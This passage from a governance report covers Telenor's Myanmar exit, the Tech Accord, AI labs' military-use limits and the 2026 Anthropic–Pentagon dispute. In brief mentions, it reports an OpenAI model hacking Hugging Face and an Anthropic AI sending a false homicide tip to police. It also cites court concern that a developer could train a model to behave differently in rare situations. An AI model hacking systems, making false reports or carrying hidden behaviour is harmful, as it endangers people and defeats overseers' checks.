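Sanctions help explain why Telenor refused live interception. European and Norwegian rules had restricted intercept equipment for Myanmar since 2018, and the system needed software updates that the sanctions prohibited. Telenor would have broken Norwegian law by switching it on, but no such law stopped it from handing over call records. Telenor also admitted that it would probably have activated the system if its employees had been threatened.

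Telenor considered leaving by returning its licence, shutting the network down at once, or selling. In July 2021 it announced a $105 million sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, arguing that this would keep customers connected and preserve an operator independent of the military. By November it was publicly known that the junta wanted a local majority owner. M1 found a partner in Shwe Byain Phyu, a conglomerate with close ties to the military, and the sale went through in March 2022.

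The buyers received the customer records and the intercept system. Telenor said it could not delete the records because its data centre was in an area under martial law, where employees who destroyed them might have faced execution. The contract did not require M1 to adopt any human rights policies, so Telenor's promises did not carry over to the new owners, as had also happened when American companies sold their South African businesses. A study that Telenor funded as part of the complaint process concluded that people should assume live interception was active on all four of Myanmar's mobile networks by 2024.

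SOMO, a Dutch research group, had filed the complaint in July 2021 on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar, eight months before the sale closed. Telenor said formal mediation would endanger its staff and did not begin it until June 2022, after it had handed over the data. The talks produced an interim agreement but broke down over a fund to help people at risk. The complainants wanted Telenor to pay $180 million, or $10 per customer. SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale* blames the breakdown on Telenor's refusal to discuss its contribution, while Telenor says the complainants added new demands.

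In December 2025 the contact point found that Telenor had failed to examine the human rights risks adequately. It mainly criticized Telenor for always putting its employees' safety first, without asking in each case whether a customer faced greater danger. It also faulted Telenor for having no exit plan before the coup and for not reassessing the sale when the junta demanded a local owner. Telenor (2025) disagreed with several conclusions and pointed to the pressure it had been under.

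The criticism about staff is hard to judge, because Telenor withheld its security assessments, so the contact point could not test them. Few managers would ask an engineer in Yangon to risk execution to protect a stranger's call records. The criticism about planning is much stronger, because Telenor could have looked for ways to store less data while Myanmar still had an elected government, so that fewer records could later pass to the junta or the new owners.

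The Global Network Initiative (GNI) had judged the company much more favorably, finding that it had made good-faith efforts. Customers and their families have since gone to the Norwegian courts, which, unlike GNI or the contact point, can award compensation.

### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

In April 2018, 34 technology companies led by Microsoft signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which came closer than GNI's code to setting a red line. The signatories promised, "We will not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere." They also promised to protect all their customers, whoever the attacker was, and to share information about threats.

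In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that technology companies give no assistance in offensive operations. The 2018 text is narrower, prohibiting help only with attacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises", so a company could help one government attack another government's systems. The text does not define "innocent" or assign anyone to decide who is. It also does not cover cases in which a government obtains the same information through a legal order, as the United States did under PRISM.

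In a chapter of Broeders and van den Berg's *Governing Cyberspace* (2020), Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez contrast the Accord with GNI because the Accord has no outside assessors and no public procedure for holding members to account. Its signatories promise only to report publicly on their progress.

By July 2019 the Accord had 110 signatories, but only 40 had published a statement about joining. Some described the Accord as an effort against cybercrime, while one compared it to NATO's promise of collective defence. Gorwa and Peez suspect that many smaller firms signed to be seen alongside Microsoft, which itself needed to regain users' trust after the Snowden disclosures. Google had not signed, and neither had any company from China, Russia or Israel. This evidence cannot show whether any company turned down government work because of the Accord, and governments keep most such work secret.

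The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Year 8 Report*, published in 2026, reports 150 signatories. Under the promise not to help with attacks, it describes contributions to British and French consultations on the trade in hacking tools. It gives no example of a signatory refusing a government request.

In an undated statement on governments' growing use of offensive operations, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord repeats its "no offense" principle and opposes private retaliation against hackers. But it treats "government-led disruption under clear legal authority" separately, and accepts that this may include "lawfully bounded private-sector technical assistance". A signatory could therefore help a government disrupt someone else's computers if the operation was lawful. That moves the Accord closer to a lawful-use clause, because the government whose requests it was meant to limit also writes much of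 the law that applies.

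## 2018 to 2026: AI labs' limits on military and surveillance use, and the Pentagon dispute

AI developers have set more precise limits on military and surveillance work than the vague joint promise in the Tech Accord, but each company set its own limits and could drop them without anyone else's agreement. Google and OpenAI dropped theirs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept two limits, and in 2026 the US government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors.

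### Google and OpenAI drop their bans

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles listing technologies it would not build. These included surveillance tools that violated international norms and any technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so.

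The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. Google's wording also gave the company wide discretion, because a general-purpose model has no principal purpose. In February 2025 Google removed the list, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules prohibited military use of its models. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI rewrote them so that its work with the Pentagon could proceed. OpenAI said it wanted to make the policy clearer.

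Neither company needed anyone's consent. When a company left the Sullivan Principles, its name disappeared from a published list, and investors could ask why. Nobody kept such a list for military AI, and no competitor had agreed to the same limits.

### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The terms stayed secret until The Intercept sued for them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

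All four companies agreed to build prototypes for the armed forces, advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, and work through simulated scenarios with its staff. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions. All four contracts also provide for refining models in areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that this closeness casts doubt on the limits the labs claim to have set. It is hard to say that Anthropic objected to military work. But an "autonomous system" can be a supply truck or a program that defends a network, so Anthropic had not agreed to help build weapons that choose their own targets.

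### Anthropic's two red lines

The best public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its other customers, allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited two uses:

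- mass surveillance of Americans;
- lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without meaningful human control.

While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so it did not at first treat them as a security problem.

Anthropic could not enforce either limit by technical means, so it depended on the government to keep its word and on someone to tell it if the government did not. Once it had delivered a model to a military network, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was later asked whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. According to The Intercept, he said he did not know.

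In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for commercial AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a lawful-use clause covering the Pentagon and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

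OpenAI accepted the clause for GenAI.mil. It announced the deal on 9 February after months of deliberation over whether its employees would tolerate it, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). When the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum two weeks later, at least one large competitor had already accepted the terms the Pentagon wanted.

### What Amodei and the Pentagon wrote to each other

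Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported that the correspondence became public in one of the lawsuits at the end of June.

Amodei gave a different reason for each red line. On weapons, he thought Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. That objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully hold records about millions of people but lack the staff to read them, and a model could read them all. A better model would make this problem worse, so only a change in the law could remove the second objection.

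Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of "all lawful use cases". The emails stayed polite. Amodei wrote on 15 January that he had based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The disagreement was also public by then. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

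### Ultimatum and designation

- **24 February 2026:** Hegseth met Amodei and told him to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused in a public statement. He wrote that the military makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.
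- **27 February:** At 3:47 p.m. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day.
- **2 March:** Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that set out the government's reasons.
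- **3 March:** Hegseth formally made the designation.
- **4 March:** Michael emailed Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.
- **5 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in California and in Washington.

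Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have implied that Claude was essential to the military, while the designation implied that it was too dangerous to keep.

### The government's case

Trump and Hegseth argued that elected leaders decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier must not have a veto. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon also denied wanting either prohibited use. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

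If so, the two red lines would have restricted the Pentagon little, but it still had practical reasons to refuse them. No statute defines "mass surveillance", so the supplier and the military could disagree during an operation about whether a use was allowed. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting on 4 December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

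The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the Pentagon in court. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but thought that letting a company control the lawful uses of a system soldiers depend on created too much uncertainty.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else, and a commander should not have to phone a company for permission during a battle. But they don't explain why Hegseth forbade contractors to use Claude even for ordinary business, such as a boot maker's accounts. To justify that ban, the government needed to show that Anthropic was dangerous. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also cited the company's insistence on terms stricter than the law and its "increasingly hostile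 manner through the press".

### OpenAI's agreement and its case for signing

On 28 February OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", and on 2 March the company announced additional wording on surveillance.

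| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, added 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Wide military use, with listed exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies |
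| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Model may not "independently direct" weapons where law or policy requires human control | No change |
| Other grave decisions | No separate red line | Model may not take decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | No change |
| Enforcement | Contract only | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters, and its cleared staff take part | No change |

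The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract prohibits only what another rule already prohibits. It names a Pentagon directive of January 2023, which requires testing, senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. A weapon that met those conditions could choose its own targets without breaking the contract, although it would break Anthropic's terms.

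Suppose an analyst buys phone location data on a million Americans and asks a model who attended a protest. Anthropic's terms prohibit this. OpenAI's first version might have allowed it, because agencies can often buy such data without a warrant, and monitoring that follows some procedure is arguably not "unconstrained". OpenAI's March wording prohibits it. Now suppose the analyst searches messages collected from foreigners abroad that include replies from thousands of Americans. The Pentagon could say that it did not intend to monitor those Americans. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was "the get out of jail free card right there".

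OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. The contract language OpenAI published does not include this promise. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the promise was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

When asked what would happen if the government changed the law, OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text supports this for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. For surveillance, it mostly names statutes that Congress has amended many times, and it does not say which version applies.

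OpenAI had a better argument than Anthropic about enforcement. It kept the model on its own cloud service, ran its own filters, and had engineers with security clearances working alongside the military, so it could notice a forbidden use and stop it. Anthropic had a stricter promise but no way to see whether the Pentagon kept it. OpenAI was less convincing when it argued that cloud-only access made fully autonomous weapons impossible because such weapons would need a model on board. A model in a data centre could still send instructions to a drone over a radio link.

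OpenAI said it signed mainly because it thought the American military needed strong AI models, since its adversaries were adopting them too, and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the government and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, and told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

### What the released contracts add

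The 27 February contract document that The Intercept obtained has a section called "System Oversight" that is entirely redacted. It may contain the protections OpenAI described, but outsiders cannot check. The contract also lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

An earlier version described "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this version was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase in a draft, and the Pentagon said no active contract contained it. Neither released the final text. In the version of 27 February, the section with the same heading is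 blacked out.

The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem without complaint. But a model that almost never refuses is also worse at stopping prohibited uses, and OpenAI was relying on technical safeguards to enforce its red lines.

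Google and xAI also agreed to put their models on classified networks. A July letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), lists eight suppliers that the Pentagon announced on 1 May: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about guardrails. The documents The Intercept received on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which may have one.

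### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge one designation in a California district court and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace". Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other suppliers.

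On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that:

- The law Hegseth used concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and Anthropic did not fit that definition.
- Nothing in that law let him forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.
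- Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.
- The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It now argued that the company might poison a future version before delivery.

The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, but said it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this, since Michael was still negotiating after the designation and officials were discussing uses for Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. According to news reports in the court record, the NSA had begun using Mythos.

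The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the second designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In Judge Gregory Katsas's view, the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national ..." (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

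The two rulings applied different laws, but they also differ on whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Katsas had a point about the technology, since a developer can train a model to behave differently in rare situations and tests before delivery may miss it. But every lab could do this, and Lin had better evidence about why the government singled out Anthropic. An official who believed that the company might sabotage his weapons would have been very unlikely to email it two days later to say that a deal was close.

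On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

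| Government measure | Reach | Latest known ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Every federal agency | Unlawful as eight agencies carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | All business with Anthropic, even unrelated to the military | Unlawful |
| First designation (California case) | Purchases for national security systems | Unlawful |
| Second designation (Washington case) | Claude in Pentagon systems, whether supplied directly or through contractors | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

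In early December 2026, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon work but could sell to other agencies and do ordinary business with military contractors. The Pentagon had expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It needed about seven months to replace Anthropic, whose abilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". Anthropic's relations with the White House were better. Amodei had discussed Mythos with senior officials in April, and four days after the defeat in Washington, Anthropic joined the accord that Trump signed with six technology companies.

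### Customers and employees

Anthropic told the California court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about being associated with the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

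These are Anthropic's own estimates, and the injunction came before anyone could test them. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen during the dispute, and Lin replied that the injunction had protected it. A smaller lab without the money for two federal lawsuits might have had to give in before a judge ruled.

Employees at rival labs took Anthropic's side more openly than their employers did. In late February, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to jointly refuse the Pentagon's terms. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over the agreement. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned in a brief that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief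 in Washington, in their personal capacities.

The 2018 protest at Google succeeded within three months, but employees there were asking one company to give up one contract. In 2026 employees were asking several companies to refuse the Pentagon at the same time, and OpenAI signed an agreement with it within days.

### No shared code, and little joint action

When the dispute began, the labs had joint pledges on safety but no shared code on military use. OpenAI wrote that its red lines were "generally shared by several other frontier labs", but none of those labs had promised the others to keep them, so a lab that accepted a lawful-use clause broke no agreement. No outsider assessed whether the labs kept to the red lines.

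The Pentagon could therefore deal with the labs one at a time. Hegseth pointed to the other vendors when he pressed Amodei, and OpenAI's agreement gave the military a substitute on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also refused the clause that week, the Pentagon would have had no leading American model for its classified networks unless it accepted some limits. It might then have used the Defense Production Act, so a joint refusal might still have failed.

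There is no public sign that the companies' leaders tried one. The closest they came to a common position was OpenAI's request that all labs get the same terms, which would have put the other labs under a lawful-use clause. Amodei rejected that approach in a 27 February message to staff that leaked a few days later. He called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "just straight up lies".

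Companies found it easier to oppose the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic than to oppose the clause. In the Washington case, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic at the main stage and one supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former military leaders, and four technology trade associations, whose members had reason to fear similar treatment. No rival lab filed a brief in its own name.

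OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of frontier labs, cloud providers and its own officials to discuss new AI capabilities and privacy. The group would give the labs a regular place to discuss military use, but the Pentagon, their customer, would run it.

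## 2023 to 2026: Safety pledges that AI labs have signed together

AI labs had no agreement about military customers when the Pentagon dispute began, but they had been making joint safety pledges since 2023. The pledges mostly concern accidents, criminal misuse and models that escape human control. They are still the labs' closest thing to a shared code, and researchers have scored how well companies kept the earlier ones.

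### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies. Apple brought the total to sixteen the next year. The companies promised to:

- have staff and outsiders look for dangers in a new model before its release;
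- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws;
- help people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- study harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

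Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best available in mid-2023. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The text did not say who would check compliance or set a penalty for breaking a promise. A company that broke one risked bad publicity and perhaps legal action by the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against firms that deceive their customers.

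### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The group was much more international than the American one and included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later.

Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds, meaning levels of risk that the company would find intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

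That is a promise to refuse, which the 2023 text did not contain, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides when a model has crossed one. Signatories also only had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published details of the safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no body could decide who was right.

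### How companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

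A zero on security means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit under the rubric. The company might still guard its weights well and withhold the details to keep them from thieves. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of poor security, but they show that the public could not tell whether most companies had kept this promise.

The Seoul commitments led companies to publish safety frameworks that outsiders could compare. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any company put a number on the risk it would tolerate or said which capabilities would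 make it pause development.

The criteria were demanding, and a young industry might reasonably score badly against nuclear power or aviation. The missing pause is more serious because the Seoul text had promised one. Both studies also graded documents, much as Ranking Digital Rights does with phone companies, so neither could establish what a lab did when a safety test conflicted with a release date.

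### Anthropic makes a promise depend on its rivals

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and other labs later published similar frameworks. Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. This promise generally did not depend on what anyone else did, though later versions of the policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was already creating the same danger without them.

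In February 2026, the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic replaced that rule. It now promises to delay alone only if it has a significant lead over its rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version added regular public risk reports, with some outside review.

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and adequate safeguards will take four months to build. If the nearest rival is six months behind, Anthropic can wait and still release first. If the rival is two weeks behind, a similar model will reach the public even if Anthropic waits, perhaps with worse safeguards. The old rule required Anthropic to wait in both cases, and the new one requires it only when the rival is six months behind.

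Kaplan's argument is reasonable for one company, but it creates a problem if every company reasons the same way. In a close race no lab has a significant lead, so a rule like this would let all of them go ahead just when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is. And the change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind.

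Anthropic did not make its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons depend on rivals, although OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon. There is a good reason to treat these limits differently from a delay. A delay is worthwhile mainly if it makes the world safer, which depends on what other labs do. A company may refuse to help with mass surveillance simply because it does not want to take part, even if someone else will.

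### What rivals share through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats from attackers, and new capabilities that worried them.

Labs have also used the forum against competitors. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three labs were sharing information through it to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a company sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, in breach of the rival's terms of service.

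The labs have clear reasons to cooperate on this, since copying hurts all three and a lab loses no customers by warning the others about a suspicious group of accounts. No member can profit by leaving the arrangement and helping the copiers, whereas a lab could profit by taking a government contract that they had all agreed to refuse. The forum is good evidence that rivals can build channels for sensitive information, but it provides little evidence about whether they would keep a promise they could profit by breaking.

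### The staff letter and the accord of September 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement addressed to the US government. Pielemeier (2026), who directs the Global Network Initiative and so has a professional interest in outside oversight, compared it with three other open letters on AI in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*. The employees said competition between companies and countries was hindering safety work, and asked the government to help "buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They wanted the government to do something the companies had not managed by themselves, whereas in February staff at Google and OpenAI had wanted their employers to stand together against the government.

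Public worry grew after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for slower development, but the pledge that followed did not slow it down.

The accord began at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft. About a week after the dinner, on 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon came to lunch that day but did not sign. The one-page text has appeared under two names, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and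 the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Each company promised "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from breaking into computer systems. It would give the staff running those controls enough authority, work with an "independent external auditor", and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already done or promised some of this. The accord also said "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as Congress did with the Sullivan Principles in 1986.

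The text contained no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with the White House, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
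| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse found no indication of what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

### The self-governing structure reported in October

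*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by October the six companies were working on different versions of a system for regulating themselves and perhaps one another. They had not agreed on a text, so outsiders had nothing to check yet.

The companies' published proposals were far apart. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared them on audits and on who could stop a release:

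- Anthropic wanted a public agency able to block dangerous models, and auditors assigned to companies at random.
- OpenAI wanted independent audits in every state law and a stronger federal testing centre, but did not say whether the centre could halt a release.
- Google proposed a body that the industry would fund and the government supervise. Established audit firms would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process.
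- Meta offered the government access to partly trained models but opposed reviews before release. Its policy statement did not mention external audits, although Zuckerberg had drafted an accord that required them.

These differences matter because the accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Google's version would concentrate on procedures, as the Global Network Initiative's assessments do. Anthropic's random assignment of auditors would prevent a company from picking a lenient one.

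Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, replied that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" for companies. The demand was sensible, but it came only weeks after Trump praised the companies for policing themselves.

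### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions between Britain and the United States, ran confidential talks over the autumn and published ten principles on 4 December. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part.

It is unclear whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, called them signatories. The Ditchley Foundation described them as participants who had contributed to the text, and OpenAI's representative said the company "welcomed" the principles. A company that later ignores the principles could say it never promised to follow them.

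Most of the principles are very general, such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that each comes with practical implications. One is that if AI helps make the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security, the people affected should be able to appeal to a person. Governments make many of those decisions, so this goes further towards limiting state use of AI than anything in the American accord. But no organisation checks whether companies follow the principles, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the text but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens.

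### The case for and against the 2026 pledges

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. Congress was at an impasse over AI, and Johnson told reporters that technical advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a House task force, as Duball reported. The Global Network Initiative published its first full assessment results more than five years after its code. The AI companies will have auditors three months after signing if they meet their deadlines.

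A short voluntary text is also easy to change. Today's controls may not suit next year's models, and a company can revise an internal standard faster than Congress can amend a law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions unanswered. He wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers markets to regulation. The accord adds external auditors and board committees, which the 2023 commitments did not include.

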